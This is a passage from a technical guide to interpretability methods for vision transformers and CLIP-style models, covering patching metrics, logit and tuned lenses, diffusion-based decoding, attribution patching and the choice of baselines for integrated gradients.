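| Model | Logit-difference thresholds | KL thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.00000005 to 0.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000005 to 0.00002 |

They plot the accuracy of the resulting circuits against the share of connections removed, but don't say which criterion worked better. The test also favours the logit difference, because it scores a circuit by its accuracy on the target class and not by how well it preserves the model's other probabilities.

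The thresholds depend heavily on the scale of the output. Those for OpenCLIP's logit difference are 50 to 100 times smaller than the ViT's, so a threshold chosen for one model would be useless for the other.

### CLIP: similarity to a caption

The standard procedure for using CLIP as a classifier, as *FPT-Noise* (2025) sets it out, starts by putting each class name into a template such as "This is a photo of a [CLASS]". The researcher then computes

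s_i = (f · g_i) / (‖f‖ ‖g_i‖)

where f is the image's vector and g_i is the vector of caption i. This is their cosine similarity, and the highest one gives the predicted class. The two captions with "cat" and "dog" can then supply the logit difference for a patching experiment.

To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned constant, the inverse of the temperature, before softmax. The constant is about 100 in the released models. Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "cat" and 0.23 for "dog", and these are the only captions. Multiplying by 100 gives a logit difference of 5 and a probability of 99.3% for "cat". Without the constant, the difference is 0.05 and the probability is 51%. The constant cancels in the normalised logit difference, but probability and KL divergence depend on it.

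Joseph and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that they left the constant out. Intact CLIP's loss is 6.762, barely below the ln 1,000 = 6.908 that results from assigning equal probability to 1,000 classes. This would be strange for a model that recognises many of the images if the constant had been included. Setting the residual stream to zero raised CLIP's loss by only 0.146, while the same ablation in DINO raised the loss from about 1.9 to about 7. The two losses are on different scales, so these figures don't show that CLIP depends less on its residual stream. A missing constant could also explain the small OpenCLIP thresholds in the Vi-CD experiments.

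Dividing by the length of the image vector has a less obvious effect: a component can lower a caption's score even though its own output resembles the caption. *From What to How* (2025) estimates the effect of a component on the similarity as proportional to

m − s cos(v, x)

Here m is how well the component's own direction v matches the caption, s is the similarity of the whole image to the caption, and x is the image's vector. Suppose m = 0.20 and s = 0.25. If the cosine between v and x is 0.5, the component's effect is positive, at 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075. If the cosine is 0.9, the effect is negative, at 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.025, because the component mostly lengthens x in a direction that matches the caption less well than the rest of the image does.

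A small change in similarity can greatly change the prediction. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, patched activations in CLIP and measured the change in similarity between the image and the correct caption. In one example about colour, the similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.25. If the model multiplies similarities by 100 to get logits, this adds 7 to the caption's logit and multiplies its odds by about 1,100, provided the other captions' logits stay the same. Activations from matched examples had a larger effect than activations from random ones, so the shift wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. However, the largest shifts came from components next to the output, where replacing an activation is close to replacing the output itself. For LLaVA, Thube reports a flip rate of 23%, which can't be compared with a change in similarity.

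### How captions and labels affect the result

Measuring an effect with a single caption leaves out the control that a wrong answer provides. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) added noise to images, restored one CLIP token at a time and measured the share of the lost image-caption similarity that each token recovered. For the caption "the lady with the blue shirt", one token recovered 0.718 of it. But the score would also rise if the token made the image match every caption better. A second caption, such as "the lady with the red shirt", would test whether the effect was specific to blue.

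S and colleagues conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the object, because a token's effect was almost unrelated to its overlap with the object's box (a correlation of 0.062 over 100 samples). Their overlap measure weakens this conclusion because it divides the area shared by the image patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. The token that restored 0.718 scored 0.049, so it may have been entirely inside the box. Other influential tokens had no overlap with the box, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

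The wording of the template affects the caption vectors, and therefore the measured effect, even if nothing inside the image encoder changes. Averaging over several templates makes the result depend less on any one of them. The set of labels also matters, because adding "kitten" lowers the probability of "cat" in every run, although it leaves the logit difference between "cat" and "dog" unchanged.

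Labels can complicate even a simple count of successes, as in Żukowska and colleagues' test of typographic attacks. When they wrote "cat" around the border of a picture, they counted the attack as successful only if OpenCLIP chose the label "tabby, tabby cat". This happened 19.7% of the time, but the label was among the top five 61.8% of the time. For "poodle", where the label was "standard poodle", the figures were 15.4% and 54.6%. Labels for other kinds of cat and poodle may sometimes have ranked higher, in which case the written words influenced the model more often than the success rates suggest.

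### DINO and other encoders without classes

DINO learns by producing matching outputs for different views of the same image, and its CLS token, as *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) explains, isn't tied to any class. Each way of reading the vector rests on a different assumption:

| Measure | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled images and a trained layer | The labels cover what matters, and a weighted sum of the vector's entries can predict them |
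| Nearest neighbours | A collection of reference images | Images with similar vectors have similar content |
| Distance to the clean embedding | Only the clean run | Every direction in the vector matters equally |

A linear probe gives class scores, so all the earlier formulas apply. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a typical procedure of freezing the encoder and training one layer to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It tests two inputs to the probe: the CLS token alone, and the CLS token joined to the average of the patch tokens. The choice of input affects patching, because changing patch tokens after the last layer can change the output of the second probe but cannot affect the first, which reads only the CLS token.

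A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as in Huang and Chang's counting study. Some of that information may not come from training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) controls for this by also probing networks with the same architecture but random weights.

The researcher must also decide whether to retrain the probe after the intervention. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed positional information from the embeddings of seven encoders, and linear-probe accuracy changed by at most 0.08 percentage points. The paper warns that trained evaluation layers obscure the effect of the change, presumably because they can learn to ignore positional information even when it hasn't been removed. For patching, it makes more sense to train the probe once on the intact model and keep it fixed. Retraining the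 probe instead tests whether the information is still there in any form that a probe can find.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval needs no trained layer, but the result depends on the reference images and on how hard the search is. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) set the registers of a small DINOv2 model to zero. A linear probe's accuracy fell by 18.9 percentage points, from 67.3% to 48.4%, but retrieval accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. In the retrieval test, the model had to match an image with an altered view of itself among 2,000 images. This is much easier than naming the image's class, and a version of DINOv2 without registers got 99.7% right. Zeroing may also have shifted all the embeddings in a similar way, which would make a fixed probe less accurate but leave neighbours close together.

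Distance to the clean embedding is the easiest to compute and the hardest to interpret. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers with averages, matched noise or registers from other images, the patch tokens' cosine similarity to their clean values fell to about 0.95. Probe accuracy stayed within a percentage point of normal. The embeddings had changed, but not in ways that mattered for that task. Equal distances can also hide very different amounts of damage:

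| Model with registers set to zero | Similarity to clean patch tokens | Loss in segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.605 | 9.6 points |
| DINOv3 | 0.584 | 30.9 points |

With a matched pair of images, the researcher can measure movement in the relevant direction instead. If e is the embedding, the share restored is

(e_pt − e_co) · (e_cl − e_co) / ‖e_cl − e_co‖²

This measure is 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run, like the normalised logit difference, and ignores movement perpendicular to the line between them. It needs no labels, but it includes every difference between the two images, so a change in lighting counts as well as the change from cat to dog.

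### Segmentation and other dense outputs

A segmentation model predicts a class for every pixel, so the researcher also has to choose where to measure. They can average the logit difference over the pixels of one object, or over the background to see whether the effect spreads. The usual overall score, mean intersection over union, compares the predicted and true regions for each class. Like a flip rate, it doesn't measure logit changes that leave every pixel's label the same.

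For encoders like DINO, a linear probe on each patch token can supply the classes and reveal effects that a probe on the CLS token can't. When Parodi and colleagues set the CLS token to zero throughout DINOv2, classification fell to chance because the probe's input was all zeros. The segmentation score, which came from the patch tokens, fell from 70.8% to 33.7%, so those tokens had depended on the CLS token in earlier layers. In the version with registers, the segmentation score fell by only 0.7 points.

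## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and its replacements

The measures in the previous section apply to a model's final output. A researcher may also want to know what the model would have predicted at an intermediate layer, or what a single patch token represents there. For language models, the usual tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer.

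### The lens on the CLS token

For a vision transformer with a classifier, the formula is

lens(h_l) = W · Norm(h_l) + b

Here h_l is the residual stream at one token after layer l, Norm is the model's final normalisation step, and W and b are the classifier's weights and biases. For the CLS token after the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual class scores. For an earlier layer, it gives the scores the model would produce if it skipped all later layers. The method is plausible because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a direction that means "zebra" at the end may already mean "zebra" a few layers earlier, although the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

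The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so the lens gives the same output for every image before the first attention layer. Gao and colleagues used the lens to follow the CLS token through ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning the model on blurred photographs, and recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest score. On blurred images, this layer came earlier on average in the fine-tuned models than in the original. A similar experiment with noise showed a smaller effect. Each average includes only the images for which the correct class had the highest score at some layer, so the averages for different models may cover different images.

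*PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a prediction that ranks first in the middle of the network, and that they may rely on information that never ranks first.

### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream is a sum, the final class score can be split into a share for each component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The final CLS vector is

h_L = h_0 + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

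The complication is the normalisation step. In a standard ViT, it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β. The value of σ depends on the whole sum, so the step can't be applied to each component independently. The usual solution is to keep σ at the value it had in the actual run. If a component's output is u and the classifier's weights for class c are w_c, its share of the score is

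share(u) = w_c · [γ (u − mean(u)) / σ]

The shares then add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant that comes from β and the biases.

Because the method keeps σ fixed, a component's share can differ from the effect of ablating it. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and one head supplies 2. Removing the head also changes the size of the vector. If σ falls from 2 to 1.6, the remaining 2 grows to 2 × 2/1.6 = 2.5, so the ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.5 rather than 2. The gap can be larger for components that act through later layers, because the method counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. An early head that detects edges may have a share near zero even if every later layer depends on it.

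In an example from Joseph, the attribution began to separate "tabby" and "collie" from "banana" at the eighth layer. The method is even closer to its language version in image models that have a vocabulary. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies one with a codebook of visual tokens, and measures a head's share as the difference between its contributions to the codes for a convex shape and to those for a concave one. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits CLIP's image vector by head and location and uses short texts to describe what each late head contributes. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) explains that this split needs adapting for transformers with window or grid attention.

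### Why patch tokens are a harder case

A language model is trained to make a prediction at every position, so its output layer works on every token. Most ViT classifiers learn to classify an image using only the CLS token from the last layer. Applying the classification head to a patch token therefore assumes that patch tokens represent classes in the same way as the CLS token.

In models that classify from the CLS token, the last layer is a particularly odd place to apply the lens to patch tokens. The classifier doesn't use that layer's patch tokens, so training never corrects them. They may still be readable because the same attention and MLP weights process every token, and those weights are trained through the CLS token. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) avoids the problem by reading patch tokens one layer earlier in these models.

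Some classifiers average the patch tokens instead of using a CLS token. If normalisation comes before the averaging, then for N patch tokens

W · [(1/N) Σ Norm(h_i)] + b = (1/N) Σ [W · Norm(h_i) + b]

The lens readings of the patch tokens then average exactly to the model's class scores, so each reading is that token's real contribution. This holds only for the last layer, and a single token's reading can still favor the wrong class, because only the average has to be right. DINOv2's pretrained classifier combines the two designs, since it receives the CLS token joined to the average of the patch tokens.

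### The emoji lens

Joseph applied the classifier to every patch token of an ImageNet ViT without any further training. The results appear as a grid of emojis, each showing the top class for its patch. In a photograph of a cat in a toilet, the classifier labeled the patches covering the cat as cat and those covering the toilet as toilet. Joseph calls this emergent segmentation because the model was trained only to give each whole image one label.

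In a layer-by-layer reading of the same photograph, the lens labelled the animal a dog before the ninth block. The reading before the tenth block was the first to label it a cat. Earlier layers gave poor results, which surprised Joseph and a reader who commented on the post. Joseph suggested that the layers might not share the same coordinates, and warned that the readings could be misleading until someone checked them with a trained lens.

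The classifier must give every square one of only 1,000 labels. This helps explain the "abaya" label mentioned earlier, since ImageNet has no class for children, though Joseph also suspected an ethnic bias. The limited vocabulary doesn't explain every mistake. The centre of a green apple was labelled "bagel", although ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples. The emoji lose further detail because there aren't enough of them to distinguish all the dog breeds.

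### Class information in patch tokens

The emoji pictures are striking, but they are only a few examples. Vilas and colleagues had already measured the effect in 2023, using five images from each class of an ImageNet subset with object outlines. They scored each token by the rank of the correct class:

identifiability = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (number of classes)

A score of 1 means the correct class came first. The table shows how often this happened in the last layer of four models.

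| Model | Patch tokens with the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.7% | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.6% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B/16 with averaged patch tokens | 52.1% | 98.5% | 84.1% |

The model that averages its patch tokens had the lowest rate, even though the logit lens is best justified for that model. All four models had at least one correct token in many of the images they misclassified. Some of those images probably contain several objects, so a token can match the object in its own patch while the model predicts a different one.

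The patch tokens depended on each other for this information. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between different patch tokens in ViT-B/32, the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The intervention is severe, so some of the drop may come from disrupting the network. Blocking attention from the patch tokens to the CLS token left the rate unchanged. Tokens on the object developed class information earlier than background tokens, but both had a lot of it by the late layers.

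The lens also works on weights. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, so the classifier can score each vector without an image. In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, one vector's top classes were racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. For one vector in ViT-B/16, they were guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran, which has no obvious connection to the other four.

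Vilas and colleagues argue that the classifier is a better guide to what the model uses than linear probes. They trained a probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, then removed tokens in the order of their probe scores. The probes were often more accurate than the lens in the inner layers, but their scores didn't predict which tokens the model used. The lens-based ranking did, and removing up to 60% of the lowest-ranked tokens left accuracy intact. However, that ranking was based on how much the CLS token's lens reading would improve if it attended more to each patch token, not on the plain lens readings. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a patch token with a high "dog" score is important for the answer "dog". As the counting study showed, late patch tokens can hold readable information that has no effect on the output.

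### Models in which the background scores higher

All the models in that study were supervised classifiers, and nearly all were variants of the standard ViT. Schaffer and colleagues tested dozens of models on PartImageNet++, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They read the correct class's score at each patch token and compared the average over the object with the average over the background. For models like CLIP, the score was the similarity between the token, after CLIP's final projection, and the caption "a photo of a [class]".

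| Model | Images in which the object scores higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

In CLIP and the small DeiT, the map is almost always inverted, so the background seems to show the object more strongly than the object itself does. The inversion has little to do with classification accuracy, which was over 88% for nearly all the classifiers. Sharpness-aware training, which favours solutions that small weight changes don't disrupt, was enough to reverse the map in a standard ViT. Schaffer and colleagues also trained a version of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different loss, to test whether CLIP's loss caused the inversion. SigLIP's map was usually inverted too.

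An inverted map is possible because the lens skips the learned matrix that an attention head applies to information from a patch token before it reaches the CLS token. If this matrix reverses a direction, a patch token pointing away from "elephant" pushes the CLS token towards "elephant". Training optimizes only the final result, so the model can learn a matrix that reverses the direction or one that preserves it. Schaffer and colleagues proved that in a one-layer toy transformer, infinitely many sets of weights carry out the best possible classification rule, and some of these give a normal map while others give an inverted one.

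A consistently inverted map still separates the object from the background, so it can be useful to a researcher who knows about the inversion. A figure near 50% is worse, because it can hide opposite patterns. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, for example, the map was inverted for animals and showed no clear pattern for other objects. It makes sense to test the model on some images with known outlines before using the lens on patch tokens.

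### A trained lens for each layer

If the layers don't share the same coordinates, one remedy is to learn a translation between them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced this method for language models. The tuned lens gives each layer a matrix A_l and a vector c_l, and keeps the model's output layer W:

tuned lens(h_l) = W (A_l h_l + c_l)

Training adjusts A_l and c_l to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. In language models, learning a new output layer for each depth instead took much more training and often gave worse predictions. The difference should matter less for images, because the output layer is smaller. In a model 768 dimensions wide, A_l has about 590,000 entries. A new output layer would need about 38 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but only 768,000 for the 1,000 ImageNet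 classes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a lens trained to match the final output may hide the intermediate steps that the researcher wants to see. Patch tokens in a ViT classifier also have no final output of their own to match. If the target is the class of the whole image, training would probably push the cat squares and the toilet squares towards the same answer, and the segmentation would disappear.

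The Jacobian lens replaces the learned translation with an average of how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a version for language models that estimates this average once, on web text. A vision version would need to estimate it on images instead.

### Nearest text and image embeddings

Another option is to avoid the output layer altogether and look for known activations that resemble the unknown one. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, did this for vision-language models, in which a small connector network feeds image tokens into a language model. The method has three steps:

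1. Run about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and store activations for their words at several layers.
2. Take the activation of an image token at any layer and find the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Return the matching words along with the phrases they came from, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues gave the top five words for each image token to GPT-5, which judged whether any of them fitted the image. Across 15 models, it accepted 68% of tokens with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. Comparing the tokens with the language model's input embeddings gave 32%. They also trained a tuned lens for four of the models:

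| Image encoder and language model | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with OLMo-7B | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
| SigLIP with Qwen2-7B | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| DINOv2 with LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| SigLIP with LLaMA3-8B | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The tuned lens made three of the four results worse. One reason may be that it, like the logit lens, predicts the next word. For an image patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a word that often follows it. Even at the language model's input, image tokens were often most similar to text activations from around layers 8 to 16, which helps explain why comparing them with the input or output vocabulary works badly.

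The 68% figure comes from a fairly generous test. GPT-5's ratings agreed well with those of human judges, but a word counted as a match even if it was only loosely related to the square or named something elsewhere in the photograph. Words for something visible in the square made up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the matches. The share of interpretable tokens also depends on how the connector was trained. It fell by 34 percentage points when Krojer and colleagues trained the connector only to classify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. They didn't test whether the matching words affect the model's answers. LatentLens can return only phrases from its collection.

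A plain image encoder has no text activations to search. A researcher can instead store patch tokens from many photographs and display the patches whose tokens are most similar to the one being studied. This works for DINO and needs no labels, but someone still has to work out what the patches have in common.

### Decoding activations into pictures

A third approach turns the activation into a new picture. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, developed it for text-to-image models. In these models, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model uses the vectors to guide the gradual transformation of random noise into an image. Toker and colleagues skipped the remaining layers of the encoder:

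picture_l = Diffusion(Norm(h_l))

This is the logit lens with a diffusion model in place of the output layer. Common animals appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while rare ones usually appeared only in the top layers. Early layers often contained the right objects in the wrong arrangement. The prompt "A cake on a cloud" produced a cake decorated with a cloud at layer 8 and the correct scene only at the end.

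*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a large CLIP image encoder with 48 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. It decoded the residual stream with Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can generate pictures from the encoder's output. On eight ImageNet photographs, the decoded images began to resemble the input at around layer 30.

Single heads were harder to read. A few in the final layers gave recognisable pictures, such as a snake, but many gave similar images that had little to do with the photograph. This is probably because a large part of a head's output is the same for every image, so when normalisation scales the output up to the size of a complete image vector, the diffusion model renders mostly that constant part.

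### The Diffusion Steering Lens

To isolate what a head adds directly, Takatsuki and colleagues developed the Diffusion Steering Lens:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and on an image of random noise, and save the activations from both runs.
2. In the noise run, replace the head's output x* with x* + α(x − x*), where x is its output on the photograph and α = 100.
3. Keep the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run, so that they can't respond to the change.
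4. Give the encoder's output to the diffusion model.

Since everything else stays fixed, the last residual stream is

h_L(steered) = h_L(noise) + α(x − x*)

Subtracting x* removes whatever the head adds regardless of the image. Multiplying by 100 makes the rest large enough to stand out from the noise run. Normalisation then removes most of the effect of the vector's size, so once α is large, increasing it further should change little. This fits Takatsuki and colleagues' finding that low values of α gave noisy pictures, while values above 10 gave stable ones.

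The new method revealed useful heads that the ordinary Diffusion Lens had missed, including one at layer 36. But because α is large, a head that adds very little can produce as clear a picture as one that adds a lot, so the picture shows what a head contributes but not how much.

Takatsuki and colleagues first tested the method by ablating heads one at a time. Heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to have a larger effect on the encoder's output. The Diffusion Lens pictures were less informative about a head's effect. Some heads whose pictures closely resembled the input still had little effect. They suggest that other heads made up for the loss, but the amplification could also explain these cases.

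Their second test was whether they could use the pictures to identify the heads that carry a particular object. They placed an image of a flower over ImageNet photographs, decoded every head, and asked LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, whether each picture's main subject was clearly a flower. Working backwards from the last layer, they ablated the heads whose pictures received a "yes" and measured whether the encoder's output moved towards its output for the original photograph.

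They compared this with two other ways of choosing heads. In the first, they directly measured how ablating each head changed the output, and treated this as the best achievable result. In the second, they chose the same number of heads per layer at random from those that had received a "no", repeating this 50 times. The steering lens almost matched the direct measurement and consistently beat the random choice. The supplement to *Decoding Vision Transformers* repeats the test with a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence.

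This is better evidence than convincing pictures alone, because it connects what the pictures show to the effect of removing the heads. The test was still fairly easy, since the overlays were large, familiar objects. Takatsuki and colleagues also warn that steering may change the content and that the diffusion model may add details of its own. The method needs a diffusion model that accepts the encoder's output, and they haven't yet used it to visualise patch tokens.

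### Features without names

A commenter on Joseph's post raised a more basic objection to looking for labels. Researchers tend to search for concepts they can already name, but a network may use categories that have no name. The commenter called such a hypothetical category a "frobnoloid" and expected images to contain more of them than text does, because people have never divided visual experience into concepts as thoroughly as they have language. Joseph agreed and added that a model like DINO, which learns without text, may be freer of human categories but also harder to understand. People sometimes coin words for subtle perceptions, as wine tasters have done with "mouthfeel".

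The logit lens can't identify a visual feature outside its fixed list of classes. LatentLens can describe features with phrases, but only phrases that someone has already written. Image decoding handles unfamiliar features better because it can show an unusual texture or kind of lighting without naming it. The researcher can then decode the same attention head on many photographs and look for what the decoded images share.

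However, a picture doesn't show which of its properties matter, just as a yellow image patch on a goldfinch can stand for several concepts. A diffusion model may also turn an unfamiliar feature into a familiar object, because it draws what it learned to draw. The flower test can't detect this mistake because it started with an object that already had a name. The first test needed no names because it compared pictures with the input by similarity, but it measured only overall resemblance.

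A researcher who has no word for a feature could still use the decoded pictures to predict which new photographs will activate the head strongly, and then test those predictions. Accurate predictions would mean that the researcher had understood something about the feature.

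## Gradient attribution and the choice of baseline image

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component tested. Testing every attention head of ViT-B/16 at each of its 197 tokens takes 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 runs for one pair of images. Gradients estimate the same effects with much less computation. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when a pixel or an activation changes slightly. One backward pass, from the output to the input, computes the gradients for every activation.

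### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses gradients to estimate all the patching effects together:

1. Run the model on the clean image and save its activations.
2. Do the same for the corrupted image.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric, such as the logit difference, in the corrupted run.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between its two activations by the gradient, entry by entry, and add up the results.

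Let a be a component's corrupted activation, a + δ its clean activation, and m the metric as a function of that activation. Activation patching measures m(a + δ) − m(a). If m were a straight line, this would equal the slope times the distance, so the estimate is

m(a + δ) − m(a) ≈ ∇m(a) · δ

Nanda calculated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

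The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the whole distance. Suppose the metric is m(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until a = 1 and then stays flat. The component's activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run:

| Direction of copying | True effect | Gradient at the start | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean into corrupted | +1 | 1 | +4 |
| Corrupted into clean | −1 | 0 | 0 |

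In the second direction, the estimate misses the component completely, even though replacing its activation removes the whole effect. Overestimates do less harm because the researcher can check the highest-scoring components with real activation patching.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in the attention layers of language models. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient shows almost no effect from a change that would redirect that attention. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for the queries and keys, which determine attention, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

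They also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 5 to the metric directly and removes 4.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5. Overestimating the 4.5 by 10% reduces the estimated effect to 5 − 4.95 = 0.05. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

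### Small and large activations

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

The main reason is normalisation. A simplified version divides a vector of two numbers by its length, and the metric is then the second number minus the first. The residual stream is (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (0, 1) in the clean run. Replacing the corrupted vector with the clean one raises the metric from −1 to 1, a true effect of 2, but the gradient estimate is 1. Changing a vector's length makes no difference after normalisation, so the gradient leaves out the part of the change that lies along the original vector. This matters less for a single head, because its output is usually a small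 part of the residual stream and points in a mostly different direction. Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant in the backward pass, which gives the correct answer of 2 in this example.

Nanda's explanation for the first MLP may not apply to images. In GPT-2 small, that layer seems to extend the token embeddings. These represent a fixed list of words, so there is little reason to expect the points on a straight line between two embeddings to be meaningful. A ViT, by contrast, computes its patch tokens from continuous pixel values.

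Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H describes how the gradient changes around the starting activation. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the main error term, so a pair of inputs with similar activations gives more reliable results. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinear steps in later layers, not to the component itself.

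For GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task, the average error for the five most important components was 18.1% of the range of true effects. Adding the second-order term reduced it to 12.0%, and applying the correction in five small steps reduced it to 3.0%. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error fell only from 51.7% to 40.7%.

A test on two robot-control models also gave mixed results. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. The estimates closely tracked the effects of real patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Both models receive camera images, but the corrupted runs changed only the written instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles corrupted images. It's safest to compare the estimates with real patching on a sample of components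 in each new model.

### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also score pixels, to show which parts of an image support a prediction. The simplest map uses the gradient at the image itself, but a confident classifier's output may be nearly flat there. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, instead averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′ to the real image x. The score of pixel i is

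IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

where f is the class score and α is the fraction of the path covered. For the function min(a, 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is ¼, and 4 × ¼ = 1, which is the true effect.

The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging over a limited number of steps, and they can check whether they used enough steps by seeing how close the scores' sum comes to this difference.

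### What counts as an absent pixel

The baseline is meant to represent an image without information, but no image is completely neutral. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so that pixel gets a score of zero however much the model relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a killer whale whose black parts receive no credit for the prediction "killer whale". Any other single colour has the same problem. (Setting the input to zero doesn't always mean black, either. If the software subtracts the average colour first, zero means grey.)

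They compared several alternatives, each of which defines absence differently:

| Baseline | What is missing | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy of the image | Fine detail | Flat areas get little credit because blurring barely changes them |
| Random colour for each pixel | All structure | A pixel can match its replacement by chance |
| The image with Gaussian noise added | Exact pixel values | Weak noise leaves most of the image visible |
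| The most distant colour for each pixel | The original colours | The baseline still contains a lot of information about the image |
| Photographs from the training set | What distinguishes this image from others | The average needs many samples |

Averaging the maps from many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. The version that samples training photographs is called expected gradients. Researchers using it don't have to choose one blank image, but they still have to choose a distribution to sample from. The training-photograph and uniform-noise baselines did well when Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the drop in the class score. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the similarity between the baseline and the replacement pixels may have helped too.

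*Back to the Baseline* tests whether replacement images remove information while staying reasonably close to the training data. None of the existing ones did both, and the model confidently predicted a class for most images that consisted entirely of the replacement. This matters for integrated gradients because its attributions explain only the difference between the model's output for the input image, f(x), and its output for the baseline, f(x′). If a blank baseline already has a high score for "maze", the attribution map for a photograph of a maze explains only the rest of the photograph's score.

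The paper proposes generating a baseline image for each model that brings the activations in the layer before the classifier as close to zero as possible. This improves the trade-off, but it gives each model a different baseline, which makes attribution maps harder to compare between models.

### Paths through pixels and activations

The images along the path can be as unnatural as the baseline. A path from a black image to a photograph of a zebra passes through darkened copies of the photograph, while a path that starts from a photograph of a horse passes through blends in which both animals are partly transparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that training does not constrain the model's gradients on such images, so these gradients may reveal little about how the model handles real photographs.

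Most of the attribution can also come from the strange images along the path. In the examples from Sturmfels and colleagues, the correct class's score rose quickly near the black baseline and then levelled off, so the largest gradients came from very dark images. Starting from a blurred copy of the input gives a more natural path, since every step is a partly blurred photograph.

Alternatively, the path can run between a component's activations in two runs:

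a(α) = a_corrupted + α(a_clean − a_corrupted)

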